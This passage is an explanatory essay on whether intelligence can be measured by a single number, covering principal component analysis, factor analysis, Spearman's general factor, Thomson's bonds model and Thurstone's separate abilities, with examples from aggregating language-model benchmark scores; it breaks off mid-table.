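# Whether intelligence can be measured by a single number, and the criticism of principal component analysis as a general measure

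## What a single number would have to do, and how principal components are computed

General intelligence is the supposed capacity that makes some people better than others at nearly every kind of mental task. The idea rests on the observation that when psychologists give the same people a battery (a set of different tests), those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. People who score well on vocabulary, for example, tend to score well on arithmetic and on puzzles about rotated shapes. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman attributed it to a single general factor, *g*. Researchers still disagree about what *g* is and whether it exists. They usually compute it by factor analysis or principal component analysis (PCA), which condense many correlated measurements into a few. AI researchers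 now apply both methods to language models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems.

Critics object that principal component analysis cannot establish that intelligence is measurable by a single number. Any table of scores has a first principal component, whatever produced the scores, so finding one does not show that a single ability lies behind them. Weights that suit one group of people also may not give a valid ranking of all minds.

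"Measuring intelligence by a single number" can mean three things, and it is easy to think that an argument about one settles another. It can mean that minds can be ranked, so that of any two, one is always at least as intelligent as the other. It can mean that the units are equal, so that the step from 100 to 110 is as large as the step from 130 to 140. It can also mean that the number represents something that produces the test scores, rather than only summarising them.

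A number can have some of these three properties without the others. Finishing places in a race give an order but no units, since the runner in second place may be a second or an hour behind the winner. A stock index has an order and units but causes nothing. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, make this point with the Dow Jones average, which results from economic activity but does not drive it. They hold that a principal component of test scores is the same kind of index. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023) distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the index that comes out of the calculation, from "theoretical *g*", the brain mechanism that supposedly produces it. Plainer names for these are statistical *g* and causal *g*. The positive manifold is an observed fact, and causal *g* is one explanation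 of it. Critics call it reification when someone treats the summary as a thing that exists and causes the scores.

### One order, or only a partial one

Suppose two agents take two tests, each marked from 0 to 1. Agent A gets 0.9 and 0.3, and agent B gets 0.4 and 0.7. Neither agent does better on both tests, so to rank them someone must decide how much each test counts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A leads by 0.72 to 0.49. With the weights swapped, B leads by 0.61 to 0.48. The agents tie when the first test carries four ninths of the weight, and the four marks give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

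A third agent with 0.95 and 0.8 would beat both A and B under any positive weights. In general, one profile ranks above another when it is at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. This is called a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. A single number gives a total order, which ranks or ties every pair, but it does so by adding a choice of weights that the profiles do not contain. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, make this criticism of comparisons of optimisation algorithms. They argue that "better on one measure, worse on another" is itself a finding, and that methods that aim at a total order cannot represent it. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of the mathematics, also describes reducing several criteria to one as a loss of information.

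The more strongly the tests correlate, the less often the order of two people depends on how the tests are weighted. If the tests are independent, one of two randomly chosen people outscores the other on both of two tests in half of all cases, but on all of ten tests in only one case in 512. If the tests all correlate at 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, one person outscores the other on every test in two thirds of cases with two tests, 40% with four and 18% with ten. The positive manifold therefore makes a ranking of people much less arbitrary, though the order of some pairs still depends on the weights.

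Some pairs can be ranked without choosing weights. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities. It splits intelligence into ten abilities, gives each 10% of the total, and puts OpenAI's language model GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten, so no choice of non-negative weights can put GPT-4 ahead.

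The size of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 depends on the formula used to combine the ten scores. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applies other formulas to the same scores and reports a plain average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give, and 27 for GPT-4. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives 16 and 0. Fourati prefers a blend of lenient and strict formulas, which gives 24 and 7. To get the 16, Fourati replaced GPT-5's score of zero on storing long-term memories with a tiny positive number, because a true zero would make the whole product zero.

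The choice of formula reflects a disagreement about whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An average assumes that it can. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on processing speed and nothing on long-term memory storage. Under equal weighting it gets nine points out of a hundred, the same as a system with an excellent memory and no speed. Fourati holds that a general intelligence must be adequate in every ability, so the weakest one limits the whole. That is a reasonable view of what "general" should mean, but test scores cannot confirm it.

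One might hope to avoid weights by counting: rank A above B if A wins on more of the measures. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on published results for 23 language models. On questions of formal logic they compared three of the models by accuracy, response time and length of output:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
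| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two out of three, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two out of three. The count goes round in a circle. By searching over sets of three measures, Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects that the benchmark covers. Averaging the ranks instead removes the circles but brings a different fault: in 44 subjects, adding one more model to the comparison could reverse the order of two models already in it. (Two of the three measures here concern cost and not ability, so this does not show that tests of ability alone would behave as badly.)

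These faults illustrate a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. No rule for combining several rankings of three or more candidates into one can accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, prevent any single ranking from always deciding the result, and compare two candidates without regard to the others. Majority counting does give a consistent order if the candidates can be placed along a line so that each measure has one peak and ranks candidates lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues found that this held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they checked. A weighted sum avoids the problem differently, by using the sizes of the scores and not just the ranks. But it has to treat a point on one test as worth a fixed number of points on another, so the order it gives depends on how the tests'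 units compare.

The remaining option is to publish the profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would test an AI system on ten mental faculties and compare its score on each with those of a representative sample of adults. Such a profile can be hard to interpret. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but if the faculties correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in eleven falls below the median on all ten. Single indices remain in wide use. The research group Epoch AI publishes one that combines many benchmark results into one scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, accepts this index as a yardstick but acknowledges that any such index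 reduces a profile with many dimensions to one number.

### How PCA finds its weights

PCA calculates the weights from the scores themselves, not from anyone's opinion of what matters. The calculation uses three quantities. The variance of a test measures how spread out its scores are. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The correlation of two tests measures how closely their scores go together. It is the average product of each person's two scores, with each score expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its test's mean. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation matrix is a square table of the correlations between every pair of tests, with 1s down the diagonal because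 every test correlates perfectly with itself.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out the method, which for *p* tests goes like this:

1. Standardise. Subtract each test's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation, so that every test has average 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the direction of greatest spread. Picture each person as a point in a space with one axis per test. Choose a weight for each test and give each person the weighted sum of their scores; among all possible weights, keep those for which the sums vary most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Otherwise one could raise the variance for ever by doubling all the weights.)
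3. Read off the answer. The best weights have a special property: multiplying the correlation matrix *R* by the list of weights *a* gives back the same list, stretched by some number λ, or *Ra* = λ*a*. Such a list is an eigenvector of the matrix and λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the weighted sum, so the largest one belongs to the first principal component.
4. Repeat, requiring each new component to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The variances of all *p* components add up to *p*, and a component's share of the total, λ/*p*, is the variance it explains.

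Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance. All its weights have the same sign, and it represents overall size. The second accounts for only 16.7% and contrasts the length of a tooth with its height and width. But the second component is more interesting in this case because it separates the teeth into two groups, which probably come from different species.

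### Four tests, and the difference from factor analysis

For example, suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. The first component's four weights are equal by symmetry, and their squares must add up to 1, so each weight is 0.5. Multiplying the first row of the correlation matrix (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by these weights gives 1.25, which is 2.5 times the weight of 0.5. The eigenvalue is therefore 2.5, or 1 + 3 × 0.5, and the first component explains 2.5/4 = 62.5% of the variance. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.5 and explain 12.5% each. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, and all four tests have a loading of 0.79 on the first component.

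Factor analysis, which starts from a model of where the scores come from, gives a different answer for the same table. In the one-factor version, each person's score on a test is a loading times an unobserved factor, plus a part specific to that test. The test-specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so two tests correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Every pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.5, so every loading is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) gives the variance explained as the sum of the squared loadings divided by the number of tests, which is 50% here.

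If the one-factor model is true, the missing 12.5 points come from variance specific to each test. The first principal component then has a variance of 2.5 out of a total of 4, with 2.0 (50%) from the common factor and 0.5 (12.5%) from the test-specific parts. The component includes test-specific variance because PCA approximates the scores themselves, whereas factor analysis models only the correlations between tests. The gap shrinks as the battery grows: with twenty tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component explains 52.5% of the variance and the factor explains 50%. The first component is most misleading in a small battery with weak correlations. Four uncorrelated tests still have a first component that explains 25% of the variance, although a factor model of them explains none.

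The statistician Shalizi describes PCA as purely algebraic. It assumes nothing about how the data arose and works on any table of numbers, so no data can refute it, whereas a factor model can be wrong. He shows this in an earlier essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), with five imaginary tests whose correlations he drew at random between 0 and 1. The best single factor had loadings of 0.782 on the first test and 0.668 on the fifth, which implies a correlation of about 0.52 between them. Their actual correlation was 0.241, and a formal test decisively rejected the model. The factor still explained 55.9% of the variance, so the model would have looked rather good to anyone who checked only that percentage.

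The two methods also score individuals differently. A component score is a weighted sum that anyone can calculate from the marks. Researchers can only estimate a factor score, because four tests give four equations per person but five unknowns (the factor and four test-specific parts). In practice the estimate is also a weighted sum of the marks. For the four tests at 0.5, the weights are again equal, so the component and the estimated factor put everyone in the same order. The choice of method matters more when asking what causes the scores, because only the factor model includes a claim about what produced them, and that claim may be false even if the model fits well.

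### What all-positive correlations guarantee

In the example all four weights were positive, so that doing better on any test raises the total. This looks like a discovery about the tests, but it follows from the positive correlations alone. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices with only positive entries, says that if every correlation in the matrix is positive, one component explains more variance than any other and all its weights are positive. (They may all come out negative on the computer, since the overall sign is arbitrary.)

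The weights are all positive because the correlations are. The variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the squared weights plus, for each pair of tests, twice the product of the two weights and the correlation. If some weights were positive and others negative, some of those products would be negative. Dropping the minus signs would raise the variance, so mixed weights cannot maximize it. Nor can a weight be zero, because that test's row of the correlation matrix, multiplied by the other weights, gives a number above zero. Shalizi's notes, *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), conclude similarly that a leading factor with positive loadings has to exist once the correlations are all positive and someone decides to fit a factor model. Treating a general component as further evidence, beyond the positive manifold, therefore counts the same fact twice.

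The theorem does not say that the first component is large, or that it is the only one that matters. Three invented batteries show the range:

| Battery | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four tests, all correlations 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Two verbal and two spatial tests, 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 across | 50% | 40% |
| Ten tests, all correlations 0.05 | 14.5% | 9.5% |

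In each battery the first component has equal positive weights on every test. But in the second battery people differ in two nearly unrelated ways, and the "general" component is just the average of the two. Reporting only that component's 50% of the variance would hide a verbal-against-spatial contrast that accounts for almost as much. In the third battery the general component is very weak.

A large share is therefore an empirical finding, but a modest one. *g, a Statistical Myth* reports that, in a thousand repetitions of the random-correlation exercise, a single factor explained 47% of the variance on average. When Shalizi drew the correlations from the range 0 to 0.5, the average fell to 29%. These shares are close to the typical correlation in each exercise. For tests that all correlate equally, the factor's share is exactly that correlation, so "one factor explains half the variance"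 may mean little more than "the tests correlate at about 0.5".

### What the result depends on

The weights depend on which tests are in the battery. In the table's battery of two verbal and two spatial tests, each test has the same weight. If a third verbal test replaces one of the spatial tests and the correlations otherwise stay the same, the first component explains 65% of the variance, and the remaining spatial test has less than a fifth of the weight of each verbal test, even though nobody's abilities have changed. Dropping a test can also raise the share of variance explained. When Shalizi removed the test with the weakest loading from his five random ones, the single factor's share rose from 55.9% to 67.9%.

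Defenders of *g* reply that this hardly happens with varied, real test batteries. *The g-factor explained for mathematicians*, an informal explainer by a mathematician, states the claim in its strong form and mentions a correlation of 0.91 between the *g* from a set of video games and the *g* from a standard IQ test. It gives no references, so the figure is weak evidence by itself, but the claim is serious, and even van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom allow that components from different subtests may correlate highly. If the claim is right, it is a fact about people and the tests psychologists give them. PCA does not guarantee it, and it might not hold for other kinds of mind.

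The sample matters as much as the battery. When Shalizi kept only the simulated people who scored above 120 on the first test, where the average was 100, the correlation between the first and fifth tests fell from 0.241 to 0.017, and the correlation between the second and fifth fell from 0.002 to −0.161. The Perron-Frobenius guarantee no longer holds once the matrix has a negative entry. Defenders of *g* use the same effect to explain why IQ is a poor predictor of who does best among students at a highly selective university. A very mixed sample has the opposite effect. In a group of five-year-olds and adults, nearly everything correlates, including shoe size and vocabulary, and the first component mostly measures age.

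The result of PCA depends on how the tests are scaled. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5, and the marks on one have a standard deviation of 10 while those on the other have a standard deviation of 1. Without standardising, PCA gives the second test about a twentieth of the weight of the first, and the component explains 99% of the variance. After standardising, the weights are equal and the share is 75%. Researchers usually standardise for this reason. Doing so removes the effect of changes such as marking out of 100 instead of out of 10, but not of changes that stretch one part of a scale more than another, such as taking logarithms, which can alter the correlations. Standardising is also a choice to treat one standard deviation in this particular sample as equally important on every test.

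Because the averages, standard deviations and correlations all come from the sample, adding new subjects changes the weights. Agents A and B could then swap ranks even if neither changed any answers. Fixing the weights in advance on a reference group prevents this, but then everyone's score depends on how that group happened to vary.

An ability that all subjects share equally has no variance, so it gets no weight. (In practice the researcher drops the test, because standardising it would mean dividing by zero.) Almost every adult can follow a simple spoken request or recognise a familiar face, so a test of either would add almost nothing to a component computed from adults, however much intelligence the task requires. An ability that all subjects lack also gets no weight. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, so a PCA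 of the two systems would leave it out, even though it was GPT-5's largest shortfall against a well-educated adult.

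## Spearman's general factor and Thomson's counterexample, 1904 to 1939

Spearman inferred *g* from a pattern in a table of correlations, not by computing principal components. Correlations can all be positive without showing that pattern, so new data could have contradicted him, which cannot happen with a first principal component. Objections to PCA do not refute his argument, but other objections did.

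### The schoolchildren of 1904

When Spearman began, the evidence for a general ability was weak. Researchers at Columbia University had compared students' results on laboratory tests with their course marks and found an average correlation of 0.06. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed careless testing. The Columbia students had taken 22 tests in 45 minutes, while the examiner also noted the shape of their noses and ears. Spearman used a few simple tests instead.

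Spearman's first subjects were the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire. For each child he found the smallest difference in pitch, in brightness and in weight that the child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. He compared these results with three rankings of the children's intelligence: one for cleverness in school, and two for common sense, each made by one of the two oldest children. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

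Errors of measurement weaken correlations, because two inaccurate measures of the same thing do not agree perfectly. To correct for this, Spearman divided the 0.38 by the geometric mean of two other averages, the correlation of the rankings with one another (0.55) and of the sensory tests with one another (0.25). The result, 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), is about 1. He concluded that what the rankings had in common was the same as what the senses had in common. He checked the formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should. But this check did not establish that 24 children were enough. If the sensory tests had correlated at 0.35 instead of 0.25, an ordinary chance difference in so small a group, the result would have been 0.87.

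The better-known figures come from a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow. There Spearman had examination results in four subjects for 33 boys, together with a test of pitch. He compared each boy's place in school with his place in order of age, and took the difference to represent native capacity. He also set aside the eleven boys who were not learning music. He had a reason for each step, but each one raised the figure he was after: the corrected correlation between pitch and school subjects went from 0.45 to 0.69 when he removed age, and to 0.78 when he removed the eleven boys. For the remaining 22 he also had a ranking of musical ability. The uncorrected correlations were:

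| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations shrink from left to right and from top to bottom, except for two ties and one reversal (mathematics correlates less with pitch than with music). Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. One odd consequence is that musical ability correlated more strongly with Classics than with the ability to tell two notes apart.

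Spearman explained the hierarchy with what is now called a one-factor model, in which each test depends on a general factor and on a specific factor of its own. The more a test depends on the general factor, the higher all its correlations are. He estimated that general intelligence correlated at 0.99 with Classics, 0.86 with mathematics and 0.70 with music. He hoped such estimates would put public examinations on a rational basis, because examiners could calculate how well a mark in Greek syntax, for example, predicts a candidate's ability as an administrator.

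A single factor with loadings of 0.96, 0.87, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.65 fits the table, reproducing all fifteen correlations to within 0.07. But a sample of 22 boys is very small. Spearman put the probable error of his correlations (the margin that chance exceeds half the time) at between 0.01 and 0.03. The usual formula gives about 0.12 for a correlation of 0.40 among 22 people, so he could easily have missed a moderate departure from the pattern.

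### The tetrad condition

Spearman's model makes a prediction that goes beyond positive correlations. In a one-factor model the correlation of two tests is the product of their loadings, *r*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂. Among people who all have the same amount of *g*, the two tests should then not correlate at all. Statisticians call the correlation that remains after holding something constant a partial correlation, and for *g* it is

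(*r*₁₂ − *a*₁*a*₂) / √((1 − *a*₁²)(1 − *a*₂²)),

which is zero exactly when *r*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂. Spearman had used the same formula to remove the effect of age. But age is on record and *g* is not, so nobody can pick out people with equal *g* and look.

Four tests get round the difficulty. Multiply the correlation of tests 1 and 2 by that of tests 3 and 4, and the model gives *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄. Pair the tests in either of the other two ways and the same four loadings appear in the product. The model therefore requires that

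*r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃,

and anyone can check this without knowing the loadings. The 1904 paper argued from the hierarchy. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, put the condition in this form and called it the tetrad equation. In the preparatory school's table, the three products for Classics, French, English and mathematics are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close. The earlier invented battery of two verbal and two spatial tests gives 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, so it fails the tetrad condition completely despite its all-positive correlations.

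Correlations from a sample never satisfy the equation exactly, and for years Spearman could not calculate how large a deviation chance would produce. Instead, he checked how closely the columns of the correlation table correlated with each other. If one factor explains all the correlations, any two columns are proportional, so they should correlate at 1 after a correction for sampling error.

As Spearman states the theorem, the tetrad equation holds throughout a table if and only if every score can be divided into a general part and a specific part. Dividing the scores this way does not show that the mind is divided into the same parts. Spearman partly accepted this. He wrote that *g* is in the first place only a magnitude, defined by where it occurs and not by what it is, and that whether it should be called intelligence is a further question.

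### Thomson's dice and the theory of bonds

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that scores could meet the condition without any general factor. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), which he wrote in 1914 and held back because of the war, replaced the mental tests with dice. In one example, the first total is the sum of 20 dice. The second is the sum of 21 dice, five left as they fell in the first throw and 16 others newly thrown. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate because they share five dice. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of dice in the two totals: 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

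Thomson designed ten such "tests" from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards several, but never more than five. Spearman had argued that factors shared by only some tests would produce separate blocks of high correlations, but he had assumed that the groups of tests sharing each factor do not overlap. Thomson's groups did overlap, and the correlations they implied differed from those of a perfect hierarchy by only 0.016 on average. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart.

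Thomson and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate 36 boys each taking the ten tests. The results averaged 1.04 on Spearman's column criterion, where 1 indicates a general factor, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Only four pairs of columns met Spearman's conditions for applying it. Thomson called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which is the obvious weakness of his counterexample. Spearman raised something like this objection in a note printed after the paper. Thomson replied that the arrangement would still satisfy the criterion, which is true and enough to defeat the proof, but does not make the arrangement likely. He treated the matter as a general question in probability in *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* (1919), and developed the answer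 through successive editions of his textbook *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, first published in 1939. In this later theory, the overlaps are random because the mind contains a great many small independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random selection of them. Thomson left open what a bond is. It might be inherited, or it might be a habit or a piece of knowledge.

To derive the correlations, suppose there are *N* bonds, each varying from person to person with variance 1, and that a test score is the sum of the bonds the test draws on.

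1. Test 1 draws on a share *p*₁ of the bonds and test 2 on a share *p*₂. Because the bonds are independent, their variances add, so the two scores have variances of *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N*.
2. Since each selection is random, the tests are expected to have *p*₁*p*₂*N* bonds in common. Only these make the scores vary together, so their covariance is *p*₁*p*₂*N*.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations: *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

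Take four tests that draw on 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 of the bonds:

| Two tests | Correlation | Other two | Correlation | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.3024 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 2 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.3024 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.3024 |

The three products are equal, as Spearman's theory requires, although no single ability produced the scores. A factor analyst would find one general factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, explaining 57.5% of the variance. That percentage is just the share of the bonds that each test uses, averaged over the four tests.

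These are expected values, and the actual correlations will reliably be close to them only if there are many bonds. The correlation between tests 3 and 4 would typically differ from 0.42 by about 0.06 with a hundred bonds, and by about 0.006 with ten thousand, which is too little for a study of ordinary size to detect. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) returned to the model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, and *g, a Statistical Myth* simulates a version of it.

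### Spearman's answers

One of Spearman's two replies in 1927 was that Thomson's model did not conflict with his theory. Even if chance produces the hierarchy, he argued, the tetrad equation still holds, people still have their values of *g*, and the most that follows is that *g* may result from many small elements. This is correct, because in Thomson's model the sum of all *N* bonds correlates at √*p* with each test, and the tests no longer correlate among people with the same sum. The sum therefore has every property that Spearman's equations require of *g*. But the reply defends *g* only as a statistical quantity, since a sum of thousands of unrelated elements is an index of them and not a single ability that causes the scores.

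Spearman's other reply, which he thought conclusive, was that Thomson's theory would make people nearly equal. If everyone has a fair throw of the dice for each of a very large number of elements, the high and low throws nearly cancel out. The totals of 10,000 fair dice average 35,000, with a standard deviation of about 170, or half of one per cent of the average. Spearman argued that real people differ more than that, so the dice must be loaded in some people's favour, and that *g* measures this loading.

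This does not refute Thomson. Test marks have no natural zero, so nobody knows whether the gap between a low mark and a high one represents half of one per cent of a person's mental resources or half of all of them. Correlations also do not depend on the size of the spread. Loaded dice would amount to a general factor, but Spearman had to prove that the dice were loaded. Thomson's own answer was no better. According to Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a commentary that takes Spearman's side, Thomson suggested that people might differ in the average level or the quality of their bonds. But people who differ in the average level of all their bonds differ in something general, so this answer reintroduces *g*.

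Tredoux raises a more serious objection to Thomson's claim that the laws of probability alone make the tetrad differences tend to zero. The derivation also assumes that every bond in the pool can contribute to any test. If verbal tests drew on one part of the pool and spatial tests on another, the tetrad differences would not tend to zero. Tredoux argues that a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson's theory assumes *g* and does not explain it.

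That is a fair description of the assumption, but the two theories still predict different effects of an intervention, even though they predict identical correlations. Strengthening a single general ability should improve every test in proportion to its loading, whereas strengthening a few bonds should improve only the tests that use them. Thomson seems to have cared mostly about this difference in interpretation. He said in 1950 that he would drop his opposition if factors were accepted as statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than a cost-of-living index, but he removed this concession from the next edition.

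### The failure of the strict theory

Thomson showed that a table could satisfy the tetrad equation without a general factor. Meanwhile, it was becoming clear that many tables did not satisfy it. Spearman had already found in 1904 that two Latin papers from the preparatory school had more in common than the general factor could account for, as did two French papers. By 1927 he had found that crossing out every *a* on a page and crossing out every *e* shared more than *g*, as did counting dots singly and in threes. Memory for syllables and memory for numbers also overlapped beyond *g*, which worried him more because it pointed to a fairly broad ability to memorise. He called factors that occur in some but not all of a battery's tests "group factors".

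Spearman's way of handling overlaps between tests weakened the theory. Specific factors have to be independent only when two tests are "quite different", and Spearman counted tests as quite different as long as the tetrad equation held. A failure of the equation therefore never counts against the general factor, because it shows only that two of the tests were too similar. His further claim that such overlaps are rare and narrow can still be refuted.

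According to *g, a Statistical Myth*, larger and more varied sets of tests left partial correlations too large to be due to chance, even after controlling for the general factor, and nobody now seriously defends Spearman's theory in its original form. The same evidence rules out the simplest version of Thomson's bonds theory, in which each test draws on a purely random selection of bonds, because that version also predicts vanishing tetrads. To explain the remaining correlations, Thomson could appeal to overlapping group factors, as in his dice example of 1916, while the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone built models with several common factors.

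### Where principal component analysis came from

PCA developed separately from Spearman's work. The statistician Karl Pearson published it in 1901 as a geometrical method for finding the straight line or flat plane closest to a cloud of points, not as a measure of intelligence. Ordinary regression treats one quantity as known exactly and measures errors only in the other, which makes little sense when both contain errors. Pearson instead measured each point's distance at right angles to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point's squared distance from the centre of the cloud is its squared distance along the line plus its squared distance from the line. This total is the same for any line through the centre, so the line closest to the points is also the line along which they vary most, which is the first principal component. From 1905 Pearson was in dispute with Spearman over the correction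 for errors of measurement.

The American statistician Harold Hotelling brought the method to psychology in 1933, apparently without knowing of Pearson's paper, and gave it its present name. He had mental tests in mind from the start. His aim was closer to Spearman's than to Pearson's, because he hoped to replace a large set of correlated scores with a smaller set of independent variables that determined them. He called these variables "components" because "factors" already had another meaning in mathematics.

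One of Hotelling's examples used four tests taken by 140 seventh-grade children, measuring speed and "power" in reading and in arithmetic. The two reading tests correlated at 0.698 and the two arithmetic tests at 0.594, while the correlations between reading and arithmetic ranged from −0.061 to 0.264. The tetrad products are 0.41, 0.02 and −0.005, so no single factor can account for the scores. The first principal component still has positive weights on all four tests and explains 46% of the variance. The second, which contrasts reading with arithmetic, explains 37%.

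## Thurstone's separate abilities, Gould's objection and the replies, 1934 to 1998

Describing the results of Hotelling's four school tests takes two dimensions. These can be reading and arithmetic, or general attainment and the difference between the two subjects, and both pairs fit the correlations equally well. L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, built his theory of intelligence around this ambiguity. Half a century later, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould based the best-known argument against *g* on it.

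### Thurstone's case for several abilities

Spearman's tetrad condition tests whether a single common factor is enough for a battery. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) thought that a failure of the test showed only that the battery needed more than one common factor, and that one of these might still be intelligence. He complained that supporters of *g* instead blamed the battery for containing tests that were too similar, while opponents concluded that there was no *g*. He granted that the positive correlations between tests were enough to make it legitimate to assume a common factor of intelligence, but he denied that anyone had shown which factor it was.

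His reason was that a researcher can easily assemble several batteries that each satisfy the tetrad condition, each with its own *g*. If the researcher then mixes a few tests from each, the condition fails, and the correlations don't show which of the earlier factors was the general one. Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman. A colleague had calculated all fifteen thousand tetrad differences for the battery. Thurstone found that two factors were enough to account for the correlations, and the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had taken the perceptual cluster to represent *g* and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to take the verbal cluster as *g* and attribute the rest to perceptual ability.

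Thurstone pictured each test as an arrow from a common origin. The squared length of the arrow is the proportion of the test's variance due to factors it shares with other tests. The correlation between two tests is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so highly correlated tests point in similar directions and uncorrelated tests are at right angles. The correlations determine how many dimensions the arrows need. In one study, 1,300 people underlined which of sixty adjectives described someone they knew, and five factors reproduced the correlations almost to within chance error. But the correlations don't determine where the axes go, because rotating the axes leaves every length and angle unchanged. Thurstone compared this to a physicist's choice between describing an acceleration by one force or by its components along three axes, and he thought it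 pointless to ask how many forces there "really" are.

Thurstone still had to decide where to put the axes. Since mental tests all correlate positively, their arrows form roughly a cone, and an axis down the middle has positive loadings on every test. Any further axis at right angles to it must have some negative loadings, and Thurstone could not see what a negative ability would be. He preferred axes along the edges of the cone, so that each test was a sum of positive amounts of several abilities. He called the middle axis a "fictitious central intellective factor", useful for rough practical purposes but probably without psychological or genetic meaning. He hoped the edge axes would match independent genetic elements, but this was a guess about biology that no table of correlations could have confirmed.

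Thurstone developed this preference into a rule he called simple structure, which was to turn the axes until each test has large loadings on as few factors as possible and loadings near zero on the rest. His 1938 monograph, *Primary Mental Abilities*, applied the rule to more than fifty tests taken by 240 students. Instead of one general factor, he reported separate abilities, usually listed as verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

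### Two descriptions of the same four tests

The table shows why the position of the axes matters so much. It gives the loadings of four invented tests on two uncorrelated factors, before and after a 45-degree rotation of the axes.

| Test | General factor | Contrast | Ability A | Ability B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
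| 4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

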